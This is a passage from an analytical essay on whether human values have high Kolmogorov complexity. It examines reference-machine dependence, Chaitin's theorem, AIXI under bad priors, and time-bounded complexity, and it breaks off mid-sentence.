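Nobody knows K(V) on any ordinary machine, but we can ask how much the language would matter for specifications of different sizes. Suppose the complexity in one language is 100 bits, 8,000 bits (the size of Arbital's illustrative 1,000-byte specification), or 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). Suppose also that switching to a second language changes the complexity, in either direction, by at most 1,000 bits in one case and at most 100,000 bits in another. The complexity in the second language would then fall within these limits.

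| Complexity in the first language | Constant of 1,000 bits | Constant of 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | at most 1,100 | at most 100,100 |
| 8,000 bits | 7,000 to 9,000 | at most 108,000 |
| 10,000,000 bits | 9,999,000 to 10,001,000 | 9,900,000 to 10,100,000 |

For a 100-bit specification, even the smaller constant is ten times the specification's length. Whether such a specification counts as simple therefore depends almost entirely on the language, and a claim that human values take 100 bits rather than 500 would mean little without a named machine.

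For a specification of 8,000 bits, the answer depends on which languages are compared. Switching between two minimal languages might change the figure by an eighth, so the specification would still be about a kilobyte long. With constants as large as Bauwens and colleagues suggest, the invariance theorem no longer sets any lower limit, and the second language might have a program of a few bits. This is awkward for the complexity thesis, because its best-known illustration is about this size, and the choice between a logician's language and a programmer's could determine whether it counts as complex.

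For an estimate of 10 million bits, the choice of language hardly matters. A constant of 1,000 bits changes the figure by 0.01 per cent, and a constant of 100,000 bits changes it by 1 per cent. People who believe that values are this complex can ignore the choice among existing minimal and practical languages, although they can't ignore T. The objection from programming languages is therefore strongest against modest estimates of the complexity of values.

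How large a constant is tolerable also depends on how K is used. The mathematician Leonid Levin, whom Bauwens and colleagues quote, pointed out that complexity often appears as an exponent, where a practically acceptable constant is only tens of bits. MIRI's argument about randomly generated utility functions uses K in this way. If the chance of randomly generating a particular goal is about 2^(−K), a difference of 10 bits changes the chance by a factor of about a thousand, and a difference of 1,000 bits changes it by a factor of 2^1000. If K for a goal is 8,000 bits, give or take 1,000, the chance could be anything from 2^(−9000) to 2^(−7000). MIRI's conclusion still holds because both are effectively zero, but an argument that needed the chance itself, or the ratio between the chances of two goals, would fail.

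A programming language could also have a trained language model with a trillion parameters built into it. At 8 to 16 bits per parameter, the interpreter for that language would need about 10^13 bits. Complexities in it could therefore differ from those in Tromp's language by up to about 10^13 bits, which is a million times the size of the largest specification in the table.

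## Is there a natural reference machine that would settle the number?

Tromp's lambda calculus and a language with a trillion-parameter model inside it are both valid reference machines. Human values might take millions of bits to specify in lambda calculus and only a few hundred in the language with the model. Anyone who wants to say that human values are complex, without specifying a machine, needs a reason to prefer one of these languages. Ideally, a rule would pick out one machine, or a family of machines that nearly agree, without referring to human values. Such a rule would exclude T, the machine that prints a full specification of human values when given a single bit.

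Agreeing on a reference machine would also fix the number, but nobody has established a standard. Levin proposed a specific language in 1977 and thought some version of it might differ from other natural choices by only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues report that nobody seems to have used it since, for any practical or theoretical purpose. They say much the same of a version of Lisp that Chaitin designed.

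A standard reference machine would also settle less than a standard metre does. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the taller of two people stays taller, but switching reference machines can change which of two goals is simpler. Agreeing on a machine would give human values a definite complexity, but that figure might reflect the choice of machine more than the values.

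### Weighting machines by how easily others imitate them

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010, preprint 2006), by the physicist Markus Müller, is the most ambitious attempt to do without a convention. He starts from a machine like T, except that it contains a string s of a million coin flips instead of V. As before, this machine needs only one bit to imitate an ordinary machine U, but U needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so a machine should get more weight if other machines can imitate it easily.

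To turn this into numbers, he feeds a universal machine random bits, one coin flip at a time. A machine that has already read some bits acts as a new machine on the rest of the input. For example, T after reading a 1 is U. Each flip therefore moves us from one machine to another, and if one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, we take the other. This is a Markov process, a random walk in which the next step depends only on the current position. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities, one for each machine, that another step leaves unchanged, those probabilities could serve as weights that nobody had picked by hand.

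Let μ(U) be the weight of machine U, and let P_U(s) be the chance that U prints s when coin flips supply its program. Short programs are likelier to come up by chance, so −log P_U(s) is close to K_U(s), with logarithms to base 2. The machine-independent versions would be

P(s) = the sum of μ(U) × P_U(s) over all universal machines U, and K(s) = −log P(s).

A toy case with only two machines shows why this looked promising. T always leads to U, and U leads to T about once in 2^1,000,000 steps, so T's weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). T prints s half the time, so it adds only about 2^(−1,000,001) to P(s), while U adds about 2^(−1,000,000). Building s into T therefore lowers the complexity of s by less than one bit.

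With all universal machines included, however, Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He built an endless chain of machines, M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, in which M_i reads i bits. If all of those bits are zeros, the walk goes to U, and otherwise it goes on to M_(i+1). Every machine in the chain is universal, because the right number of zeros always leads to U. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M_1, 1/4 at M_2, 1/8 at M_3, and so on, so the chance of never leaving it is

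(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

A walk that reaches M_1 thus has at least a 29 per cent chance of continuing along the chain forever. Since the walk can reach M_1 from any universal machine, the long-run probability of its being at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

The method does work on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set returns to a chosen universal machine U whenever a chosen reset string appears in the input. The walk therefore keeps returning to U, so it has a stationary distribution. But someone has to choose U and the reset string. With a reset string of 10 bits, the version of U in the set gets a weight of at least 1/1,024. If we choose T, which has V built into it, as U, Müller's bounds imply that human values have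 a complexity of at most 11 bits.

Müller also gives a reason to expect every other attempt to fail. If we change every machine in a set so that it outputs the one-bit string 0 where it used to output V, and V where it used to output 0, but leave all other outputs alone, the machines still imitate each other exactly as before. They therefore keep their weights, but V now has the complexity that 0 used to have. Müller interprets such swaps as renaming the objects that the strings describe. For example, one physicist could encode the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, and another by listing their velocities first.

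This argument rules out any method based only on how machines imitate each other, but Müller offers the wider conclusion as his opinion, not as a theorem. One might object that only short renamings should count, since reordering positions and velocities takes a short program, whereas swapping V with 0 takes a program that contains V. But we need a reference machine to measure how long a renaming is.

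Averaging over machines with weights we choose doesn't help either. Solomonoff induction uses probabilities much like P_U to predict the next bit of a sequence. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any weighted average of these probabilities over all universal machines equals those of some single universal machine. Choosing the weights is therefore another way of choosing a machine. If T gets a weight of one quarter, V has a probability of at least 1/8 and a complexity of at most three bits, however we distribute the remaining weight.

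### The short-interpreter test

A simpler proposal, from Marcus Hutter in 2005, is to start with a plain machine R and accept another machine only if R can imitate it with a short program, say of at most 1,000 bits. Suppose R is the ordinary machine U, on which V takes 10 million bits. Then T fails because the program R needs to imitate it must contain nearly all of V. On any machine that passes, V takes at least 9,999,000 bits. We can also require that the other machine imitate R with a similarly short program, which excludes machines on which V is much more complex than on R.

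The test works well once we have R, but R is a reference machine too. Suppose someone starts with T instead. T passes because it needs no extra bits to imitate itself. U meets the original requirement, since T needs only one bit to imitate it, but it fails the reverse one, because U needs about 10 million bits to imitate T. With T as the reference, U is the defective machine, since it can't print human values without a huge program. Requiring R to be simple doesn't settle the choice, because a machine's simplicity is the length of its description in some language, and we then have to choose that language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that the test merely moves the choice to the reference machine.

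Some defenders of Solomonoff's theory argue that the choice becomes easier if we think about encodings instead of machines. A universal machine takes a code for another machine, along with an input, and does what that machine would do. If two universal machines use the same codes, they give the same output for every input, so K is the same on both, however they work inside. We therefore only have to choose a list of codes, and it may be easier to agree on a natural list than on a natural machine.

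This makes T's trick easy to spot, because T gives the short code 0 to a machine that only prints V. I don't think it narrows the choice much further. The two numbering schemes that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe are both regular, yet they lead to very different constants. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out a more general problem. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives the most likely items the shortest codes, so any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity.

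### When does a bad machine do damage?

Leike and Hutter studied what happens to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, when its reference machine is bad. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for what an agent with unlimited computing power could do.

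Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. The machine puts a lot of weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever (which they call "hell") once the agent departs from it.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.01. The construction gives the threatening environment about 99 per cent of the weight and leaves about 1 per cent for AIXI's ordinary beliefs. The expected reward is then at most 0.0099 for disobeying and more than 0.01 for obeying, so AIXI obeys. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because the two sets of beliefs predict the same observations until it disobeys. If the task is to predict bits, AIXI will stick to the policy even if it gets only one bit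 in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

In another construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, the machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits from the program. Every sequence of actions then has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simple environments more weight. If AIXI and the measure use different reference machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure entirely subjective.

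The short-interpreter test wouldn't exclude all of these machines. The interpreter for a threatening machine has to describe the policy it enforces, and "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The test excludes only biases that take a long program to state. That is enough if human values take 10 million bits on R, because they wouldn't fit in a 1,000-bit interpreter, but a machine with all of them built in could pass if they take only 800 bits.

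Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes can't exceed a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine changes that limit by a constant, and since the sequence never ends, the share of wrong predictions still falls to zero. AIXI has no such guarantee because its early beliefs determine which evidence it ever sees.

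Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that as a sequence grows, the choice of machine has less and less effect on its complexity relative to its length, but for one given sequence the choice can change the complexity by "literally anything".

The complexity thesis is a claim about one fixed object, so the choice of machine can decide whether it is true. Arbital's version is about an AI that can't observe humans after its builders complete it, so no later evidence would make up for a bad choice. An AI that kept observing people would be more like the predictor, and a bad choice might lead it to make only a limited number of mistakes about what they want. If it learned by acting, though, it could still get stuck as AIXI does.

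Another way to avoid choosing a reference machine is to assert only what holds on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) recommends this for Algorithmic Idealism, a theory that uses algorithmic probability to make predictions. Applying this restriction to human values would leave the thesis almost empty, because T is one of those machines.

### Do physics or human practice narrow the choice?

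One reply is that nobody uses T, and that the languages people do use would give roughly the same number if human values took millions of bits. I think this is a good reply to anyone who cites T to dismiss the thesis, but it assumes that the complexity of values is large and that the languages that happen to exist are a fair sample.

Bédard appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. By this principle, no physical device used as a reference machine could give complexities lower than those on U by more than a constant. This extends the invariance theorem to physical devices, but it doesn't limit the size of the constant or favour any one device.

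We could also prefer machines with fewer parts. A chip with V wired into it would need roughly 10 million bits' worth of extra circuitry, which an engineer could see without comparing how machines imitate each other, so Müller's renaming argument doesn't obviously apply. This rule would exclude T, but someone would have to decide what counts as one part, and different decisions could easily shift the result by thousands of bits.

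Ebtekar and colleagues start from human practice and give up on absolute simplicity. They measure how accessible a piece of information is from an "information vantage point", which is everything that someone already has available. In their example, a reader with nothing else needs the full text of *Hamlet*, while one with the right software needs only a compressed file. Someone with a computer connected to the internet needs only a one-line download command, and someone who owns the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer that can also look up all this existing information.

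An AI with a library and people to question might need only a short pointer to human values, such as "what these people care about". But the length of that pointer again measures conditional complexity, which can be low even when K(V) is very high, just as "Text of Hamlet" is a short name for a long play.

Bauwens and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that large language models might supply the probabilities for judging whether a coincidence is suspicious. Training on human writing helps here, because an event that somebody predicted should count as simple. They note that people would still have to agree on a model and its training data. For measuring the complexity of human values, the same training is a drawback, because the reference machine would already contain much of what we want to measure. So human practice can narrow the choice of machine, but the more the machine reflects human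 concerns, the less we can learn from it about how much information an AI without that background would need.

This is a reason to prefer the logicians' minimal languages, which nobody designed with human values in mind. None of them is uniquely natural, but a defender of the thesis can name one. "Human values take more than a million bits in binary lambda calculus" is true or false for any exact specification of those values, and switching to combinatory logic would barely change the figure.

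## Can anyone compute the complexity of human values, or prove that it is high?

No algorithm computes K for every string, and nobody can prove from the usual axioms of mathematics that any particular string has a complexity above a fixed and fairly low limit. Suppose someone wrote out an exact specification of human values and claimed that its complexity was more than a million bits in binary lambda calculus. A shorter program that output the specification would refute the claim, but nobody could prove the claim from those axioms even if it were true. People who believe the complexity thesis therefore have to rely on evidence weaker than proof.

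### Why no program computes K

The proof comes from Berry's paradox, which Bédard states with the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has 19 syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly can't be described in so few. This isn't a proof in English, because nobody has defined what counts as a description. Using programs instead of phrases supplies that definition and turns the paradox into a proof.

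No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one existed, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. If the code for K and the search takes 10,000 bits, and the number one million takes another 20, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Longer code for K doesn't avoid this, because doubling the threshold adds only one bit to the program, so the threshold can always be raised above the program's length.

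Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, uses the same argument to prove something stronger. Suppose a procedure gives only a lower bound, a number that K(x) is certain to reach or exceed, and gives no answer for some strings. There must be a limit to how large its answers can get, because otherwise we could use it in the search instead of K and get the same contradiction. That limit is roughly the length of the procedure itself, so a short, reliable test can't certify that anything is very complex.

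Upper bounds are easier to get. We can run all the programs up to a certain length side by side, a few steps at a time, and keep track of the shortest one that has printed x so far. Its length can only fall, and according to *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008), it reaches K(x) after a finite number of steps that we have no way to bound. We can't tell when this has happened, since a shorter program that is still running might print x later. Setting a generous time limit doesn't help. Bédard defines B(n) as the longest time that any program of at most n bits runs before halting, and B(n) eventually grows faster than any computable function.

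This procedure also needs a copy of x to compare with each program's output. If we know human values only by asking people about cases, the procedure can't confirm even an upper bound, because the comparisons would never end. Grünwald and Vitányi make this point about functions in general.

File compressors such as gzip have similar limits. A compressed file and its decompressor together make a program that outputs the original file, so their combined length is an upper bound on the file's K. But gzip can miss a much shorter program, as it did for Tromp's string of ones, so a file that it can't shrink may still be very simple. Someone who ran gzip on a large collection of moral judgements would also be measuring how people worded them and which cases they discussed. A better compressor could reduce this upper bound, but no compressor could prove that it can't be reduced further.

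The thesis is meaningful even though K is uncomputable, because K(V) is a definite number once we have fixed V and a reference machine. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the definition is useful, although nobody can compute K for most strings, because it turns vague intuitions, such as the idea that most strings have no pattern, into provable statements.

### Chaitin's theorem

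A proof about one string doesn't have to come from a general procedure. Nobody has a program that decides every question in arithmetic, but mathematicians still prove theorems one at a time. Somebody might likewise hope to prove that K(V) is high.

A theorem that Chaitin first obtained in 1970 limits how high anyone can prove the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x to be. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. Such a program can also list every theorem by going through all possible texts in order and keeping the valid proofs. A system is sound if all its theorems are true. For every sound formal system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x.

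Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls L the "complexity barrier" and gives a short proof. Consider a program that lists the theorems of the system until it finds one that says "K(x) is greater than L" for some specific x. It then prints that x and halts. Let u be the length of all its code except the number L, which takes about log L bits to write. Now choose L large enough that

u + log L < L.

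For example, if u is 5,000 bits, L can be 5,014, because that number takes 13 bits to write and the whole program is then 5,013 bits long. If the system had a theorem of this form, the program would find one and print its x. That x would then have a 5,013-bit program, but according to the theorem its complexity is greater than 5,014. A sound system can't prove anything false, so it has no such theorem, and the program searches forever.

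The proof also works under a weaker assumption than soundness, which is a strong one. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the result for any consistent system that includes some basic arithmetic. It also shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable L from a description of the system, but that no algorithm can take any such system and produce a specific string whose complexity is above the barrier.

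Shen describes tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. The complexity of this string is almost certainly above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. Both can prove that nearly all strings of that length are this complex, but not that any particular string is.

### How high is the barrier?

L depends on the reference machine and the axioms, and Baez notes that strange choices can make it as large or as small as we like. For ordinary choices it seems to be quite low. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin measured programs in a version of Lisp he had designed for the purpose, and found that a formal system of N bits can't prove that any specific object has complexity above N + 2,359 bits. A later version of the work, with the same title, uses a revised Lisp and lowers the constant to 994 bits.

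These figures don't show how large N is for the systems that mathematicians use. Baez asked a programmer, Bruce Smith, to estimate L for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and Smith put it at a few thousand bytes, or perhaps less. Shen gives a rough upper limit of 100,000 bits for arithmetic or set theory, with most natural choices of machine.

For set theory, people have since written explicit programs that perform most of the same computation. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists Turing machines whose behaviour can't be settled in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation for mathematics, assuming ZF is consistent and sound. The first, from May 2016, had 7,910 states, where a state is roughly a line of the machine's rule table. The current record is 215 states, set on 21 October 2026. That machine goes through all possible proofs in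 ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. With two symbols on the tape, each state needs two rules, and each rule specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. That makes about 4,200 bits for 215 states, compared with roughly 237,000 bits for the 2016 machine.

The 4,200 bits aren't an estimate of L, because Chaitin's program would have to look for a proof of "K(x) is greater than L" instead of "0 = 1", then extract x and print it. "K(x) is greater than L" is also much longer to write in the language of set theory, because it has to specify how the reference machine works. But since a system of proofs fits into 4,200 bits, L for set theory is plausibly thousands of bits rather than hundreds of thousands.

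Arbital's illustrative specification of 8,000 bits is therefore close to the barrier and could be on either side, depending on the machine and on how compactly someone can write the search. If human values take 10 million bits, the statement that K(V) is greater than one million would be true but far beyond what set theory can prove on any ordinary machine.

Below the barrier, proofs may exist but are very hard to find. To prove that no program of n bits or fewer prints x, we have to rule out every program that hasn't halted yet, for instance by showing that it never will. BusyBeaverWiki reports a computer-checked proof of the longest time that any halting Turing machine with five states can run. Running all the five-state machines for that long reveals everything they will ever print. A string that none of them prints needs a machine with at least six states, or about 58 bits of rules. Nobody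 has proved the corresponding running time for six states, so this method gives lower bounds of only a few dozen bits, less than the length of the word "happiness" in ordinary text encoding.

Adding axioms raises the barrier, but by Chaitin's bound, a sound system needs nearly 10 million bits of axioms to prove that K(V) is above 10 million. We could adopt "K(V) is greater than 10 million" as an axiom, but that would assume what we wanted to prove, and the axiom would have to contain a full description of V to refer to it.

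The theorem applies to people as well as computers. Its proof uses only the fact that a program can list everything the system proves, so it doesn't matter who or what finds the proofs. A more capable mathematician or a faster computer would find existing proofs sooner, but no proof of this kind exists. Bédard recounts Turing's argument that a machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure, so a person following such a procedure is subject to the same limit.

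People can also come to accept new axioms because they seem right. If this process were a reliable procedure, Chaitin's bound would still apply, with N as the complexity of the procedure. For a whole human brain, N could be much more than 10 million bits. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that nobody could know that K(V) is high. But someone who claimed to know it without a proof would need a trustworthy sense of which long strings have no short program. There is little reason to think that people have one, since they see no pattern in the digits of π, which a short program can generate.

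### Most strings are incompressible, but are human values?

Arbital's article concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that every simple proposal for human values must fail. Its main reason for expecting them to fail in advance is a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no short description, and according to the article fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes.

That figure is true but far too modest. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, and 990 bytes are 7,920 bits, so the saving is 80 bits. By the counting bound, the share of strings that can be shortened by 80 bits or more is below

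2^(1−80) = 2^(−79),

or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. The article's 1 in 1,024 is 2^(−10), which suggests that its authors counted ten bytes as ten bits. With the correct figure, the argument looks overwhelming.

However, the figure is a share of all possible strings. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that this share becomes a probability if the data came from fair coin tosses, but nobody thinks human values were produced that way.

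The same reasoning gives wrong answers for most things that people write down. A page of English is about 1,000 to 3,000 bytes, and ordinary compressors shorten English text considerably, although the counting argument would put the odds against this at trillions of trillions to one. Pictures can be even more misleading. Baez describes a 2009 video of a detailed alien planet, generated by a program of less than 4 kilobytes, although the program also relies on Windows and the computer's graphics drivers. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape with a very simple equation. An object may come from a short rule even if it looks complicated and nobody has managed to simplify it.

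The argument also assumes the length of the string. If V were a typical 1,000-byte string, K(V) would be about 8,000 bits, and if it were a typical 10-byte string, K(V) would be about 80 bits. We can't find the right length for human values by counting strings, so whoever makes the argument has to choose one, and that choice determines nearly all of the complexity the argument is supposed to establish.

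### What a lower bound needs

There is a sound version of the argument, but it requires a theory of where human values came from. Suppose that some random process produces x, and let P(x) be the probability that it produces that particular string. Then for any number c,

the chance that K(x) ≤ −log P(x) − c is at most 2^(−c).

Here K is the prefix version and the logarithm is to base 2. −log P(x) measures how surprising it would be for the process to produce x. For 8,000 fair coin tosses, every string has probability 2^(−8000), so −log P(x) is 8,000 and the rule gives much the same result as the counting bound. For other processes, the figure varies from string to string.

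The proof takes a few lines. It relies on the Kraft inequality, which Grünwald and Vitányi use throughout their survey. Because no valid prefix program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−K(x)) for all strings x add up to at most 1. Now call a string surprisingly simple if K(x) ≤ −log P(x) − c. Rearranging this gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−c) × 2^(−K(x)).

Adding up both sides over all the surprisingly simple strings shows that the chance of getting one of them is at most 2^(−c).

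Suppose evolution and culture settled 1,000 yes-or-no features of what people care about. If each feature was equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, every possible outcome would have a probability of 2^(−1000). The chance of human values having complexity 900 or less would then be at most 2^(−100). This would be a real argument for the complexity thesis, at least for a threshold of 900 bits.

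Now suppose that selection pressures favoured one answer to each question, giving that answer a 99 per cent chance. A typical outcome would have about ten exceptions, and −log P would be about 81 bits. The lower bound has fallen by more than 90 per cent, although the list of features is just as long. The bound depends on how easily human values could have been different, and we have only one human species to judge by. Biologists might learn something from animals that evolved social lives independently, and anthropologists from isolated cultures, but nobody has turned such evidence into a probability for V.

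A low figure wouldn't prove that values are simple either. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a distribution that puts all of its probability on one complex string. The outcome is certain, so −log P(x) is zero, but K(x) is still large because the distribution itself is complex. For a distribution that a program can compute, they show that the average complexity of an outcome is at least the average of −log P(x), and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant. Similarly, if evolution were bound to produce human values, but only because of many particular facts about the Earth, K(V) might be high. To find out, we would need to know how complex the process was, which is again a question about K.

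So a lower bound on K(V) requires a quantitative model of how values arose, and the bound is only as trustworthy as the model. This doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem, because the result is a probability that depends on an empirical assumption, like the near-certainty that a million coin tosses have no short description.

### Centuries of failed reductions

The remaining evidence is that philosophers have tried for centuries to derive all value from one principle, and none of the results has won general agreement. Arbital's article mentions Bentham's reduction to pleasure and a more recent proposal from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He tried to reduce all human value to increasing the compression of sensory information, which roughly means finding new patterns in what one perceives. An agent with only that aim might prefer an endless supply of well-designed puzzles to its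 friends.

How strongly these failures count against a short rule depends on the probability, q, that people would have found the rule and recognised it as right if it existed. Suppose we initially gave a short rule a 50 per cent chance of existing. The failures should lower that to about 9 per cent if q is 90 per cent, but only to about 47 per cent if q is 10 per cent.

There are reasons to think q is fairly high for the simplest principles. Able people had strong motives to look, and everyday moral language doesn't contain many one-line principles. Most obvious candidates have had defenders, and critics have found cases in which each one seems to give terrible answers. For programs in general, though, q is probably low. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of 100 bits or fewer, and nearly all those that do anything interesting correspond to nothing a philosopher would think to write down.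 Similarly, the equation for the Mandelbrot set is short, but someone who had only pictures of the set could easily spend a lifetime without guessing the equation.

It is also hard to recognize a correct description of human values. A proposed law of planetary motion fails if it predicts the wrong positions for the planets, but when a moral principle conflicts with people's intuitions, its defenders can reply that the intuitions are wrong. Many utilitarians do, and they wouldn't agree that Bentham's reduction failed. Counting it as a failure assumes that V includes the intuitions it contradicts.

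The failed principles may not have been short as programs. "Maximise pleasure" is two words of English, but a program would have to define pleasure, and nobody knows how many bits that takes. If it took 100,000, then Bentham's critics refuted a long program, which would be little evidence about short ones. If their intuitions are right, they did show that people care about other things besides pleasure, but a short program could represent that too.

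The historical record is weakest as evidence about specifications of intermediate length. Philosophers looking for a single principle have rarely proposed a rule with 50 clauses, a table of weights and a list of exceptions, so their critics have rarely had one to refute. Such a rule might fit into 8,000 bits if its basic concepts had short definitions. The failure of past proposals is therefore reasonable evidence against one simple principle in familiar terms, but it hardly helps us choose between estimates of 8,000 bits and 10 million.

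## Do slow programs and random detail count?

K counts only the bits in a program. A program that would run for longer than the age of the universe counts the same as one of the same length that finishes in a second, and bits that record accidents count as much as bits that state a rule. Both features cause trouble for the complexity thesis. A short but very slow program might produce human values, which would make them simple, and people's whims and mistakes might make their values complex for a reason nobody cares about.

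### Human values from a simulated universe

People are part of the physical world, so a program could in principle find their values by simulating physics. The program would have to contain the laws and initial state of the universe, an address that picks out humanity, and a rule for reading values off the simulated people. Its length gives an upper bound:

K(V) ≤ K(laws and initial state) + K(address) + K(read-out rule) + a constant.

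Nobody has a complete theory of physics, so the first term is uncertain. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* puts the laws at about 500 bits, apparently a guess. A basic simulation of the strong nuclear force takes a few hundred lines of code, or roughly 100,000 bits, and better programming would shorten it. The simulation leaves out gravity, but 100,000 bits is good enough for a working figure.

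The initial state may add very little. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that the wavefunction of the universe, the quantum description of its entire state, "contains almost no algorithmic information", because its starting state and the law governing its change fix everything else. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* disputes this, partly on the ground that they may not fix what happens when black holes evaporate. The bound also assumes that a computer can simulate the laws of physics.

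Specifying where something is can take more bits than specifying the laws of physics. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* points out that a part can be more complex than the whole. A program that prints every possible book is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. By the same reasoning, the Earth is more complex than the laws of physics, since a program has to locate it. Within the observable universe, though, locating it takes few bits. The volume is about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking out one second takes another 59. The total is about 330 bits, equivalent to about 41 characters of text at 8 bits each.

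Chance makes the address longer. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the laws produce every possible outcome, each in its own branch, and the address has to specify a branch. If the laws are truly random instead, the program has to list the outcomes. In both cases, any history that leads to V will do, not just ours. If one history in a trillion leads to V, the address grows by only about 40 bits. But if history settled 1,000 yes-or-no features of our values as if by coin tosses, as in the earlier example, the address grows by about 1,000 bits, so simulating the universe doesn't save the bits needed to specify historical accidents.

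Most of the difficulty may lie in the read-out rule. A short rule can copy out the positions of particles in some region, but that doesn't tell us what anyone values. A useful rule has to find the people among the particles, present outcomes to them in a form they understand, interpret their responses and decide which responses are mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether any short rule can separate values from mistakes. If the rule takes 10 million bits, the whole program is no shorter than a 10-million-bit estimate for K(V). If the rule takes 10,000 bits, the program takes about 110,000 bits plus any needed for random detail, and the estimate could be about 90 times too high.

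With unlimited computing power, a short program wouldn't have to contain the lifetime of experience from which people learn their values, because the simulation would generate that experience again.

The 100-state machine that Arbital imagines is a program of this kind. It creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one fairly similar to humanity. Its rules would take about 1,700 bits to write down, and picking one species out of a hundred billion takes only 37. Arbital's article rejects this method because of the computing power it would need and because of "mindcrime", meaning harm to conscious beings inside the simulation. These are good reasons not to run the program, but they don't affect its length. Arbital's truth condition is limited to viable and acceptable methods, so the program doesn't refute it. A program like this would refute the plain claim that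 human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, because that claim has no such limit.

### Charging for time

Kolmogorov noticed the problem in the same 1965 paper that introduced his measure. As Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, recount, he wrote that some objects may have very short programs but need "unrealistically long computations" to reconstruct. He proposed a variant with a time limit:

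K^t(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

As t increases, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x), so each object has a curve instead of a single number. Kolmogorov promised to study these curves elsewhere but never published anything more on them.

The gap between K^t and K can be enormous. Take any time limit t and length n, and let x be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits can print within t steps. Such a string exists because there are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits. K^t(x) is therefore at least n. But a short program can find x by running all the shorter programs for t steps each and picking the first n-bit string that none of them prints. With n at 10 million and t at 10^30, K(x) might be a few thousand bits while K^t(x) is at least 10 million. Human values could conceivably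 have a gap like this, but the proof gives no reason to think they do.

With a time limit, Chaitin's theorem also no longer prevents us from proving lower bounds. To prove that K^t(V) is above 1,000 bits, we could run every program of up to 1,000 bits for t steps and check that none prints V. This check always finishes, so a proof exists whenever the statement is true. But nobody could carry out the check, because it requires running about 2^1001 programs.

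The choice of machine now matters in two ways. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the standard rule for moving from a machine M to a suitable universal machine U:

K_U^(c·t·log t)(x) ≤ K_M^t(x) + c.

Here c depends on M. The program grows by up to c bits, as in the invariance theorem, and the time limit has to grow by a factor of c log t. For 10^15 steps, log t is about 50, so the new limit is 50c times the old one. Semenov and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the machine may be one reason Kolmogorov dropped the subject, since no model of computation is the right one for measuring time.

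We also have to choose the time limit t. A limit of 10^20 steps would exclude the simulated universe and allow most programs that anyone might run. A fast program for a person's verdicts presumably exists, because brains reach verdicts in seconds, but it may have to contain much of what the brain has learned, so an estimate of millions of bits is plausible again. But the limit has to change with technology. In 1979 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 as an example of a number that is easy to describe but hard to compute, and a laptop can now find it in seconds.

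Levin's measure, from 1984, charges for time instead of limiting it:

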